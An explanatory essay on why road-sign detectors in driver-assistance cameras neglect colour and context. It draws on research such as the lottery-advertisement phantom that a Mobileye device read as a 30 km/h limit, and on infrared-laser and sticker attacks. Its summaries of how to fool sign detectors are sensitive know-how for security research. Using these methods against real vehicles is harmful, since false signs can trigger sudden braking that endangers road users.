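# How road-sign detectors disregard colour and surroundings, and the attacks this allows

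## Road signs and the systems that read them

Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, printed a lottery advertisement with 30 among its winning numbers and stuck it to the back of a car. They followed in a second car with a driver-assistance camera on the windscreen. The camera system classified the 30 as a road sign and reported a speed limit of 30 km/h.

Driver-assistance systems in cars now routinely read road signs. These systems warn the driver, or brake, steer or set the speed, based partly on what a camera detects. According to *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs* (Menon, 2026), the camera usually sits near the rear-view mirror, and the signs it picks up appear on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. A trained model called a sign detector finds road signs in the camera image and reports which sign each one is. A detector might mistake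 a lottery number on the back of a vehicle for a road sign, although a person would not slow down for it. The reasons for this mistake lie in what makes up a road sign and how the system processes the camera image.

### The cues in a road sign

A road sign's outline, colours, symbol or text, and location all point to the same meaning. Each is a cue, one kind of evidence that the object is a sign. In much of the world, signs follow the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), a treaty that gives each class of sign characteristic shapes and colours and favours the use of symbols over words. The United Nations treaty register lists 75 parties to it.

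Under the Convention, a European 30 km/h limit sign is a disc, at least 60 cm across outside towns, with a white or yellow background, a wide red border and the number in black or dark blue. It stands close to where the limit begins, normally at the side of the road but sometimes above it. Drivers can usually recognise the sign without all of these features, but not always. The sign for a compulsory minimum speed is also a disc with a number on it, normally white on blue, so a driver who went by outline and number alone could not tell a maximum of 30 from a minimum of 30. The sign that ends a limit also repeats the number, but in light grey, without the red border and with a diagonal band across it.

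The colours of genuine signs can vary within limits. Electronic signs may show a light figure on a dark panel instead of a black figure on white, but the border must stay red.

The best-known stop sign is a red octagon with STOP in white letters at least a third as high as the panel. The Convention also permits a disc with a red border, which contains the give-way sign and, near the top, the word in black or dark blue. Each country chooses one version and may write the word in its own language, so a detector trained only on octagonal signs would be of little use in a country that uses the disc.

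The United States is not on the United Nations list of participants in the Convention. It has its own rules in FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the Federal Highway Administration's manual of traffic signs, signals and markings. Under these rules, a speed limit sign is an upright white rectangle, and the circle is used only for the advance warning of a railway crossing. American warning signs are mostly diamonds, while a working paper from the United Nations (2021) describes two models permitted under the Convention, a red-bordered triangle and a square.

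FHWA standardises the colours and shapes of signs so that drivers can quickly recognise a sign's class. Maryland's motor vehicle agency (MVA) likewise teaches drivers, in *Traffic Signs*, to identify signs by shape and colour as well as by words, numbers and symbols.

Signs must also follow rules on position. On rural American roads, the bottom edge of a roadside sign must be at least 5 feet above the pavement, or 7 feet where people are likely to park or walk. FHWA also recommends at least 12 feet between a post-mounted sign and the traffic lane. A speed limit at bumper height in the middle of the lane, moving with the traffic, meets none of these standards. The Convention also commits countries to banning boards that might be mistaken for signs, but in 1968 nobody had to consider a poster, such as a lottery advertisement, that would fool a camera but hardly a driver.

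### From the camera to the dashboard

Early sign readers used the cues more or less as the rule books list them. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) recounts how engineers used the specific shapes and colours of signs with classic image processing, such as the Hough transform, which searches for simple figures like lines and circles. Neural networks then replaced these methods almost entirely. A network adjusts its internal weights over many labelled pictures until its answers match the labels. It learns whichever cues produce the right labels, without being told, for example, that a speed limit sign has a red border. The training pictures differ from country to country because the signs do. A widely used German collection has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, and a Chinese one has 100,000 in 221.

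A modern system receives each frame as a grid of pixels. In a typical research detector, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network converts the grid into layers of features (edges and curves first, then larger patterns) and produces candidate boxes, rectangles that might contain an object. Detectors process thousands of these boxes per image, according to *The Translucent Patch*, a study of stickers on camera lenses.

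The model scores each box for every class in a fixed list. A box might score 0.91 for "limit 30", 0.04 for "limit 80" and close to zero for the rest. Nassi and colleagues changed a 35 in their advertisement to a 30 because the device they tested, the Mobileye 630 PRO, does not recognise 35 km/h limits. A sign detector usually has no class for advertisements or restaurant logos either, so it can reject them only by giving every sign class a low score.

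The software then drops each box whose best score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. Where several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. Lowering the threshold catches more faded and distant signs but also lets more look-alikes through. Training raises the score for correct answers on the training pictures, but a wrong answer can also score high on an image unlike any of them, so the score is not a reliable probability even though it looks like one.

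A sign-reading system can use many frames to identify a sign. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a sign that is readable over the last 40 metres stays in view for nearly three seconds, or about 85 frames at 30 frames a second. Tracking software links the detector's boxes from frame to frame and can wait until the same answer has come up several times. This filters out detections that appear only briefly, but it does much less against a printed picture, which can look like a sign in frame after frame.

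Once the software accepts a sign, it sends the result to the display or to whatever controls the speed. The result has to stay there long after the sign has left the picture, because a limit under the Convention holds until a contrary sign or the next intersection. A mistake at this point is hard to catch. Pavlitska and colleagues note that sign recognition uses camera images alone, whereas in many other perception tasks a sensor such as lidar (ranging by laser) can make up for a camera's errors.

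### Whole frames and cropped signs

Current detectors come in two main designs. A one-stage detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") predicts boxes and class scores together, in a single pass, at many positions in the image. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first uses a small network to propose regions likely to hold an object of any kind, then uses a second part to classify each region and correct its edges. According to *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one-stage detectors are faster, which matters in a moving car, and two-stage detectors are more accurate.

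Both designs are similar in their access to a sign's surroundings. They process the whole frame, and the features inside a box draw on pixels well outside it. A network can therefore use the post, the sky and the bus behind the number, though training may not lead it to do so.

An older arrangement uses two models. A detector finds the sign, software cuts it out of the image, and a separate classifier identifies it from the cut-out alone, so the classifier cannot use the surroundings. The smallest cut-outs in the German collection are only 15 by 15 pixels.

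Pavlitska and colleagues found in their survey that attacks on such classifiers still outnumber attacks on detectors, and the results don't automatically carry over. The survey describes how Lu and colleagues tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on stop signs altered by another group's method, and neither detector was fooled. Lu's group did later fool a detector, but in real-world tests they needed large, visible changes to the sign. Another common shortcut is to test a general-purpose detector trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Such a detector recognises only one road sign, the stop sign, so testing it reveals little about speed-limit signs.

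### What a false sign can make a car do

The consequences depend on how the car uses the detector's output. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published by the engineering standards body SAE International (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The education campaign PAVE (2026) still uses this scale. According to a chart from SAE International (2021), level 0 features only warn the driver or assist for a moment. Level 1 adds support with either steering or speed, and level 2 with both. The driver must supervise constantly at all three of these levels. From level 3 the car does the driving, at least under set conditions.

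The Mobileye 630 PRO is a level 0 device with a camera and a small display, so its error about the lottery number could only produce a wrong notice. Nassi and colleagues expect the same at level 1, but they expect sudden braking or swerving at level 2 and above.

The border is probably less neat than that. Level 1 cruise control already governs speed, so a false 30 limit could slow the car if the maker lets the cruise control adopt limits from the sign detector. Even at level 0, SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists automatic emergency braking as an example, though the full standard leaves it out of its scale because it intervenes only for a moment. A false sign can directly affect the car's motion only if the maker has connected the sign detector to something besides the display.

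SAE also assigns the automation level to the feature in use, not to the car. The same false sign may therefore light an icon while the driver is steering by hand, but change the car's speed when the assistance is on. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could slow the car abruptly in front of following traffic, and that a false stop sign could cause an emergency stop among fast vehicles.

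### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has designed so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the classic form the attacker starts from a picture that the model classifies correctly and shifts its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y the right answer, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss, and the method moves every value one small step ε in that direction. Nobody on a road can adjust each pixel of a passing car's camera image, so physical attacks put the whole change into something printable, such as a sticker or a poster, which has to keep working as distance, angle and light change.

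Computing that gradient requires access to the model. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's structure, weights and data, and black-box if the attacker knows nothing of the internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A commercial car is a black box to nearly everyone outside the company that built its software. But models often make the same mistakes, so an attacker can develop an image on one model and try it on another. Pavlitska and colleagues trace this approach in sign recognition to Papernot and colleagues in 2017, who trained a substitute model on the target's outputs and found that images made for the substitute also fooled the target. Ma and colleagues likewise designed their images with full knowledge of one model before trying them on commercial cars.

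The attack using a lottery advertisement took much less work. Nassi's team changed one digit of a printed number, drove up behind the advertisement, and read the result on the Mobileye's display.

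## What it means to say a detector ignores colour or context

Nassi and colleagues concluded from the lottery result that the Mobileye device does not take a sign's colour or context into account. For colour, this could mean that the camera never records it, that the model receives it but gives it no weight, or that the model gives it too little weight to change the answer. The driver would see the same icon in all three cases, but the manufacturer would need a different repair for each, and the device might respond differently to a worn or distant sign depending on which was true.

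### Colour insensitivity and context insensitivity

A detector shows colour insensitivity if it gives the same answer when a sign's colours change and nothing else does. It shows context insensitivity if it gives the same answer wherever the sign appears. Context here means everything in the scene outside the sign's own outline, including the post, tree or vehicle that carries it. Write D(x) for the detector's answer to an image x, c for a change of the sign's colours and s for a change of its surroundings:

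colour insensitivity: D(c(x)) = D(x)

context insensitivity: D(s(x)) = D(x)

A claim that a detector ignores colour or context holds only for the specified changes and images. A detector might give the same output when a red border turns orange but a different one when it turns blue. It might also detect a crisp sign with a blue border at 10 metres but miss the same sign at 60 metres.

Whether a detector gives the same answer also depends on what counts as its answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three levels at which a network can stay the same: the activity of an inner layer, the class scores, and the final label. Identical scores always give the same label, but different scores can too. Suppose the score for "limit 30" falls from 0.91 to 0.62 when the border turns green, and the threshold is 0.5. The model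 has responded to the colour, but the display shows 30 both times, and outsiders who test a commercial car usually see only the display.

### Where colour can get lost

The camera is the earliest place. Karanam (2013), in *Interfacing Red/Clear Sensors to ADSP-BF609® Blackfin Processors*, a technical note from the chipmaker Analog Devices, explains that light sensors measure intensity and hardly respond to wavelength, so a camera needs a mosaic of tiny filters to record colour. Typical machine-vision algorithms use only brightness, and sensor makers therefore produce monochrome sensors for driver assistance. The note converts colour to brightness with

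Y = 0.59 G + 0.3 R + 0.11 B

where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a pixel. A pure red of 200 and a pure green of 102 both come out at about 60. A border in that green would look identical to the red one in the grey image, and no later software could tell them apart.

*Symmetric filter patterns for enhanced performance* (Stein and Hadassi, 2008), a patent application assigned to Mobileye, describes yellow lane markings on concrete roads that are obvious to a driver but vanish in a black-and-white image because the paint and the road are equally bright. It also gives two reasons to do without colour: black-and-white cameras work better on unlit roads, and colour images take much more memory and computing power.

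Many designs compromise by keeping only red. Texas Instruments' *ISS Image Pipe for Alternate CFA Formats* (2017) describes one common format, in which a quarter of the pixels record red and the rest record plain brightness. Such a camera can separate a red border from a green one, but a green and a blue that are equally bright may look the same. Singh, Singh and Singh (2026) report in *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* that all the high-sensitivity colour filters made for cars keep red, because red lights and signs are so important. A car with one of these filters is therefore less likely to lose red completely than one with a monochrome camera. The sensor's name may not be enough to tell whether a camera records red, since the sensor in an early system built on Mobileye's EyeQ chip came in monochrome, full-colour and red/clear versions, according to Vision Systems Design's *another step toward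 a driverless car reality*.

Even if the camera records colour, the trained model may give it little weight. For some tasks this barely affects performance. In the simulations of *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), a monochrome sensor was no worse than a colour one for detecting cars, though it might be worse for traffic lights. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues turned photographs of everyday objects grey and found that twelve networks kept between 86% and 99% of their accuracy. People kept 99.9%, so they barely need colour for this task either. Road signs, however, have colours fixed by treaty, unlike the knives and ovens in such photographs.

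The last place a detector can disregard colour is its decision rule. A model may give a sign a lower score for being the wrong colour, but if the score stays above the threshold, the software still reports the sign. The detector's output can therefore hide a large drop in score.

### An invented detector

Suppose a detector scores speed-limit signs like this:

score = 3 × outline + 3 × digits + 1 × colour + 0.5 × surroundings

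Each cue runs from 0 (absent or wrong) to 1 (perfect), and the detector accepts anything that scores 5 or more. Real networks don't follow a formula this simple.

| Object | Outline | Digits | Colour | Surroundings | Score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Wrong colours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Wrong colours, on a tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes |
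| Wrong outline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | No |
| Worn sign | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Worn sign, wrong colours | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 4.7 | No |

Colour contributes to every score this detector gives, and for the worn sign it decides the outcome. Somebody who tried only the top four objects would probably miss this and conclude that the detector goes by outline and ignores colour. When a detector accepts a miscoloured sign, that shows the right colour was unnecessary for that sign in those conditions, but the detector may still use colour.

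This happens because a perfect sign clears the threshold by 2.5 points, while colour and surroundings together contribute only 1.5, so removing both cannot cause the detector to reject it. If the outline and digits have the same quality q and the surroundings are normal, the detector accepts a sign with the right colours when 6q + 1.5 ≥ 5, which means q must be at least about 0.58. With the wrong colours, q must be at least 0.75. Colour changes the result only when q is between those two values, so a test that uses only crisp signs won't show its effect.

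With a threshold of 7, the same model would reject a perfect sign in the wrong colours, which scores 6.5, and still accept the genuine one. It would also reject the worn but genuine sign, which is a good reason not to raise the threshold.

### What accept-or-reject tests can establish

The inference about Mobileye comes from an earlier paper by the same laboratory. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed-limit signs in front of the device, which accepted signs with false colours and rejected signs with false outlines. They concluded that it "only considers the shape of a sign". But the invented detector would produce the same pattern while using all four cues. The trials support only the conclusion that the device needed a normal outline, but not normal colours, to accept a clear, projected sign. Because the team saw only the display, they also could not tell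 whether the model disregarded the colour or the camera lost it.

The narrower conclusion, that colour is unnecessary, is enough for an attacker with a sharp printer. Whether colour still contributes matters more for predicting how the detector performs at dusk, at a distance or in rain, when a small contribution could decide the result.

A graded test would come closer to settling whether the detector uses colour. The 2019 team measured how far away the device detected signs of different diameters. Repeating those drives with each sign in true and false colours would show whether the device has to be closer to detect the miscoloured ones. If it detected both versions at the same distances over many drives, that would be decent evidence that colour contributes nothing. Both versions would need the same brightness, or the effect of a difference in contrast might be mistaken for an effect of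 colour.

The choice of false colour also matters. Burgert and colleagues distinguish reliance on a cue, measured by how much accuracy falls when the cue is missing, from preference, measured by which cue determines the prediction when two conflict. A grey border only removes the colour cue, while a blue border is evidence for a different sign, because a blue disc with a number is a minimum speed sign. A detector could therefore tolerate the grey border and reject the blue one.

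Comparing cues with each other is even harder because, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, a fall in accuracy depends both on how much a model relies on a cue and on how much useful information the experimenter destroyed. Burgert's team had found that convolutional networks lost more accuracy when shapes were scrambled than when textures were smoothed. But when Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with distortion at similar estimated losses of information, five such networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture. The same problem applies to tests on signs. Recolouring a red border leaves a visible ring, whereas redrawing a disc as a star destroys the outline, so the two results do not measure how much more the device relies on outline than on colour.

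### Too invariant or too sensitive

Whether insensitivity is a fault depends on what the answer should have been. Jacobsen and colleagues bring in an "oracle", which is whatever supplies the right answer, usually a person. With o(x) for the oracle's answer and x* for the changed image, a classifier can fail in two opposite ways:

too sensitive: D(x*) ≠ D(x), although o(x*) = o(x)

too invariant: D(x*) = D(x), although o(x*) ≠ o(x)

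In an extreme case of excessive invariance, the same team made pictures that people would recognise as quite different things, yet a network gave every one exactly the same probabilities across 1,000 classes. In another experiment, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position gave away the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images. When the team removed the pixel, the network's error rate rose to about 74%, even though the digits were still legible.

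Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Engineers often train a classifier to keep its answer under any pixel change smaller than some size ε. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why no choice of ε works in general. Pixel distance does not match human judgement, since changing about 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a larger change may leave it a 3. An ε big enough to cover the harmless change also covers the one that alters the digit.

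One test used a model with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under changes up to a set size. One of the researchers redrew 50 digits by hand within that size, and the model's labels matched those of human labellers on just 12% of them. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it was based on the assumption that changes of that size never alter the digit.

Sign detectors face the same conflict between tolerating wear and noticing a change of meaning. They have to read a 30 sign in fog, under orange street lamps and after years of sun, so some invariance to colour is deliberate. If they tolerate too much variation, they also accept signs with borders that no road authority would use. The comparison is an analogy, since the experiment used small grey digits and pixel distances.

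It is also unclear whether a 30 in a green border is still a sign. Tramèr and colleagues exclude images that people cannot assign to any class, so under their definition an object that is no longer a sign would not count as an invariance failure. A sign detector still has to handle such objects, because "no sign here" is one of its possible outputs. The rule book does not recognise the green-bordered disc as a speed limit, but a driver who saw one on a post might well slow down anyway. A tester can observe that a detector is insensitive to colour, but calling that insensitivity excessive requires choosing either the rule book or the driver's judgement as the oracle.

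### Attacks that work the other way

Most published attacks on sign recognition, including small pixel perturbations and stickers on real signs, exploit the model's excessive sensitivity. They change the model's answer while people still see the original sign.

Infrared attacks do this with light that people cannot see. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser on real signs. Some car cameras lack the filter that blocks infrared and record the reflection as a coloured patch, often purple or magenta. The models misread the signs in at least 80.5% of outdoor trials from a moving vehicle. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, also chose which wrong sign the model would report. These attacks use something the camera records and a person misses, whereas colour insensitivity means that the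 system loses or disregards a difference the person sees.

The same error can count as too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on which image the altered one is compared with. Any driver would see both the original lottery advertisement and the altered version as a row of winning numbers, but the device reports a 30 limit only for the altered one, which looks like too much sensitivity. The device also gives the same reading for the altered advertisement as for a genuine 30 sign, even though the advertisement lacks the post and the roadside position, and this looks like too much invariance. The second comparison is more useful here because it identifies the missing cues.

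### Four hard cases

A faded sign still means the same thing, so a detector should recognise it despite the change in colour. This tolerance should have a limit, because a detector that tolerates complete fading can distinguish a speed-limit sign from an end-of-limit sign only by the diagonal band.

Electronic signs may reverse light and dark but must keep the red border, so a detector has to accept the reversal while still checking that the border is red. On printed signs, even a black-and-white camera can distinguish a maximum speed limit of 30 from a minimum, because only the minimum has light digits on a dark disc. An electronic maximum sign can also have light digits on a dark disc, so the detector has to rely more on the red border. The same detector could therefore need colour for the electronic sign but not for the printed one.

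A genuine sign on a lorry has every cue except the usual surroundings. The detector should report it if the lorry belongs to a road crew and the sign sets a temporary limit for traffic behind it, but not if the lorry is delivering the sign to a depot. The two images could be almost identical, so even a driver or a detector that used context well might confuse them.

A stop sign printed on a shirt has the right outline, colours and word, so a colour check would not catch it. "Stop sign" is a fair description of the picture, but the car's system has to determine whether traffic must stop there. Nassi and colleagues call a flat picture of an object a phantom if it deceives a driver-assistance system, and the shirt becomes one if a car treats it as a real sign. Ordinary training pictures may do little to prevent this, since drivers have to obey nearly every stop sign that appears in photographs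 of roads.

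## Why detectors learn shape and neglect colour and surroundings

Training changes a detector only in response to its errors on the training pictures. The software searches for weights w that make the average loss small:

average loss = [L(D_w(x₁), y₁) + … + L(D_w(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, D_w is the detector with weights w, and L is again the loss. A speed limit sign with a green border, nailed to a tree, is almost certainly not among the n pictures. The detector's output for it therefore doesn't affect the average loss, and depends on what the detector happened to learn from ordinary signs.

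Manufacturers publish little about how they train their detectors, so the evidence for most of the possible causes comes from research models, and applying it to cars is an inference. Camera hardware is the main exception, because chip and sensor makers write technical documents for their customers.

### Overlapping cues

On a genuine 30 sign, the red border, the ring and the digits nearly always appear together. Once a detector has learned the ring and the digits, using colour as well would correct few errors. Stallkamp (2011) reports that sign classes in the German benchmark GTSRB vary widely in colour and shape, but that the classes within some groups, such as speed limits, closely resemble each other. The speed limits in such a group all have the same colours, so colour can help a detector tell them from other signs and from things that are not signs, but it cannot help tell a 30 from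 an 80.

The less reliable a cue is, the less its absence should count against an object. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a candidate box contains a speed limit sign are 1 to 100, and that a ring with dark digits appears in 95% of boxes with signs and 0.1% of the others. Finding the ring and digits multiplies the odds by 950, to 9.5 to 1. Suppose also that only 80% of sign borders look red in the camera image, because of dusk, glare and fading, and that 10% of the other boxes contain something red. If the border does not look red, the odds are multiplied by 0.2/0.9, to about 2.1 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.68, which is still above a threshold of 0.5.

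If 99% of genuine borders came out red, the same missing colour would multiply the odds by 0.01/0.9 and leave a probability of just under 10%. So a detector can tolerate a wrong colour because real signs so often lose their colour. Networks don't carry out this calculation, which also wrongly assumes that the cues are independent. But training a network to minimise its errors on similar pictures should favour weighting the cues in roughly this way.

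### How signs lose their colour

The red value that a camera records for a point on a sign is a sum over all wavelengths λ:

red value = Σ E(λ) · S(λ) · F(λ)

A camera's red reading depends on the light falling on the sign (E), the share of it that the sign reflects (S), and the sensitivity of the camera's red pixels (F). Only S is a property of the sign. Sunset changes E, and a different camera changes F. In an extreme case, the only light comes from a low-pressure sodium street lamp, which emits nearly all its light at one yellow wavelength, so a red border and a grey one can differ only in brightness. The outline changes much less, since a dark ring on a light panel still looks like a ring under almost any lamp that is bright enough.

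The earliest sign detectors, built long before neural networks became standard, picked out signs by colour thresholds, according to *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020). Such a rule might count a pixel as red if its red value is at least one and a half times its green value. These methods were fast, but changes in the weather or the time of day made them less reliable. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) still lists changing illumination and degraded colour among the obstacles to accurate recognition, along with motion blur, cluttered backgrounds and partly hidden signs.

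National rules and electronic signs add more variation, but only in the panel and digits, because the border of a speed limit sign stays red. So this variation is a good explanation for why detectors accept an odd panel colour, but a poor one for why they accept a green border.

Engineers also vary colour deliberately through augmentation, which means altering training pictures at random while keeping their labels, so that the model learns to give the same answer despite the changes. By default, the YOLO software from Ultralytics, the company behind several widely used versions, shifts hue by up to 1.5% of the colour circle, or about 5 degrees. It also varies saturation by up to 70% and brightness by up to 40% either way.

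On that circle, green lies 120 degrees from red. A detector trained with the default settings sees many pale and dull red borders but no green or blue ones. It learns to tolerate fading, presumably as the engineers intended. Its tolerance of a completely different hue would have to come from elsewhere, such as the overlap between cues. But a team can raise the hue setting, and outsiders don't know what settings car suppliers use.

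### A sign reader without colour

The German benchmark provided early evidence that a network can read signs without colour. In the 2011 competition, Sermanet and LeCun entered a network that combined features from an early layer with those from a later one (*Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, 2011). Using colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it classified 98.97% of the signs correctly in the first phase, compared with 98.98% for the best entry and 98.81% for people. Afterwards they enlarged the network, switched to greyscale images, and reached 99.17%, a record at the time.

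The network's size and its use of colour changed together, so the larger size alone may explain the improvement. Still, a classifier with no colour information correctly identified more than 99% of signs. In the competition's final round, a greyscale network of the same type scored 98.31%, behind a committee of networks at 99.46%.

These scores also show a weakness in the benchmark, which contains only cut-outs of genuine signs in roughly their proper colours. A greyscale classifier cannot distinguish a red border from a green one of equal brightness, but this does not lower its score because the test contains no green borders. An engineer who chose a model by its score would therefore have no reason to require that it use colour.

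The result concerns only classification, which begins after the sign has been found. Colour may be more useful for finding a small red ring in a busy street than for reading the number inside it, and suppliers of car cameras seem to have thought so.

### What driver-assistance cameras record

To work better in the dark, some driver-assistance cameras record no colour, while others use a red/clear array, which has colour filters only on its red pixels. According to *Driver Safety and Automation*, a guide by the chipmaker indie Semiconductor, the red/clear array provides more brightness information than other colour arrays, but it can definitively identify only red and may confuse yellow and green traffic lights.

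Suppliers kept the red pixels partly for road signs. Karanam gives the example of sign-reading software that uses them to find where in the image a red speed limit sign might be. Texas Instruments recommends the format for tasks in which red is enough, such as detecting traffic signals, and a monochrome camera for tasks such as monitoring the driver. Wueller's paper on colour in automotive cameras also lists traffic signs among the uses of colour, where it adds to geometric information.

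Software can recognise red in such an image by comparing the red-filtered pixels with their clear neighbours. White paint is bright in both. A red border is bright in the red-filtered pixels but fairly dark in the clear ones, and a green border is dark in the red-filtered pixels.

The red information is coarser than the brightness information, however, because only one pixel in each block of four is red. The red image therefore has half the width and height of the brightness image. The sensor in the early EyeQ system that Vision Systems Design described was 752 pixels wide. If its lens covered 40 degrees, a 60 cm sign at 40 metres would be about 15 pixels across in the brightness image and about 8 in the red image. A border one-tenth as wide as the sign would cover less than one red pixel, so the software might make out a ring before it could establish the ring's colour. The lens angle is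 an assumption, and the sensor came in several versions, but any red/clear camera loses resolution in red.

Texas Instruments also tells its customers to switch off automatic white balance and colour correction for this format. Ordinary cameras use these steps to compensate for the colour of the light. Without them, a white panel looks redder in the evening sun than at noon, and the sign-reading software has to allow for the difference.

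Other designs checked colour late. *Monitoring unit and assistance system for motor vehicles*, a patent based on German applications from 2004, describes a monitoring unit whose sensor is about 80% monochrome. Colour filters cover strips along the edges, including the side edges, where roadside signs pass as the car approaches. Once a sign entered a strip, the software could determine its colour and use it to distinguish prohibition signs from information signs. It could not determine the colour of a sign that never reached a strip. The patent is evidence that engineers considered this design, but gives little indication of whether anyone sold it.

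Mobileye's early work on red filters had purposes other than reading signs. In Stein and Hadassi's checkerboard design, half the image is red and half is clear. The red half is 35–50% darker, so the software mainly uses it on bright days, when the clear half might wash out. At night it can use the clear half to find lanes and the red half to control the headlights. The application discusses lane markings and lamps, and these uses don't show how much colour a sign reader would use.

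The documents on commercial systems show that suppliers offered cameras with little or no colour and expected sign readers to make some use of red. They do not identify the sensor in the Mobileye 630 PRO or describe how its software used the sensor's output. Mobileye's *enhanced computer vision driver assistance* states that the company's technology identifies signs by their "shape, color, and icons". This is marketing copy and does not give the weight of each cue, but it counts against the idea that every commercial reader ignores colour. A system could use colour as the company describes and still accept a sharp sign in the wrong colours.

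### Surroundings that never reach the classifier

A classifier that receives only a cut-out of the image cannot respond to anything outside it, however it was trained. If a change s affects only pixels outside the cut-out, then D(s(x)) = D(x) exactly. The system as a whole can still respond to context if the detector that proposes the cut-out has learned to look for a post.

Full-frame detectors do receive the surroundings, so their neglect of context needs a different explanation. Architecture may be part of it. A convolutional layer computes each value from a small patch of the previous layer, so information from distant parts of the picture must pass through many layers before it can be combined. According to *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), this emphasis on nearby pixels makes convolutional networks efficient for centred signs but limits how well they model the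 wider scene. Transformers, which are newer and compare patches across the whole image, have an advantage with signs whose context matters. This explanation is inferred from how the networks work, and even a transformer will use the scene only if doing so reduces its errors in training.

Training on road scenes may put little pressure on a detector to use the surroundings. Nearly every picture in a typical sign collection comes from a camera in a car. Speed limit signs and tail lights both appear in road scenes, so the presence of a road barely changes the odds that a box contains a sign. A post directly under the box is better evidence, but if almost every ring with digits in the collection is a genuine sign, the detector can do well without checking for the post.

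Augmentation further weakens the link between a sign and its surroundings, but how much depends on the method. Mosaic augmentation joins four training pictures into one, and the default Ultralytics settings use it for most of the training. It might place a motorway beside a shopping street, which breaks up the overall layout of the scene. The post and the patch of sky next to a sign usually survive unless the edge of a tile cuts them off. Copy-paste augmentation, which is off by default in Ultralytics, removes even these by cutting an object out of one picture and putting it into another.

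### Signs pasted onto holiday snaps and kitchens

A research group in Brazil took this separation of signs from roads much further. In *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection*, Tabelini Torres, Paixão and colleagues (2019) trained a detector without any real pictures of road signs. They started with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday pictures, and removed those labelled as containing cars, lorries, traffic lights, stop signs or other street objects. They then pasted templates, the official drawings of signs, at random positions onto the remaining 58,078 photographs.

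The software varied the brightness and contrast of each picture. It also rotated and scaled the templates, added noise, softened their edges and blurred the result. The detector, a Faster R-CNN, only had to find signs, not classify them.

The detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 95.66% on real German road scenes, 3.39 points lower than when it was trained on real German scenes. This standard score combines precision (the share of reported signs that are correct) and recall (the share of actual signs that the detector finds) over the full range of thresholds. The team had scrambled the training scenes further by flipping pictures vertically at random, so some showed the road above the sky.

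The follow-up by Tabelini and colleagues gave the detector the harder task of naming each sign. They tested it on Belgian, Chinese and German collections, using 70,000 training images, including altered copies, in each of the main comparisons. The scores are mAP in percent:

| Training pictures | Belgian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates on random noise | 71.61 | 63.99 | 76.66 |
| Templates on everyday photographs | 80.28 | 83.12 | 91.75 |
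| Real road scenes | 85.50 | 89.28 | 79.50 |
| Templates on photographs, then real scenes | 89.89 | 92.62 | 98.48 |

On the two larger collections, the Belgian and the Chinese, detectors trained on real scenes beat those trained on pasted templates by only 5 or 6 points. Surroundings can account for only part of that gap, because real signs also differ from pasted drawings in other ways, such as wear, shadows and viewing angle. The real training scenes also come from the same places as the test scenes, which favours the detector trained on them. On the German collection, the detector trained on templates did better, probably because the real training set is so small, with 506 pictures containing signs in the version the 2019 study used.

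Another of the team's experiments better isolates the effect of the background. When they pasted the Chinese templates onto real road scenes without signs instead of everyday photographs, the score rose by 2.12 points, although this version also used more data. They still placed the templates at random, so the detector could learn what roads look like but not where signs stand.

They also compared their detector with two methods that paste cut-outs of real signs into real scenes. On the Chinese collection, the method that ignored location scored 89.66%, and the one that used a network to choose plausible locations scored 74.96%. This provides no evidence that a detector needs realistic positions to score well, though it doesn't prove that they do harm, because the two methods differ in more than placement.

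A detector trained to find speed-limit signs pasted into pictures of beds and dinner plates has learned little that would make it reject one on a tree. The team did not test this directly. Their test pictures all contained genuine signs on real roads, where ignoring the surroundings barely lowers a detector's score, just as ignoring colour barely lowers it on the German cut-outs. The experiments show only that a detector can reach a competitive score without learning where signs belong. It is unknown whether any car supplier trains on pasted signs.

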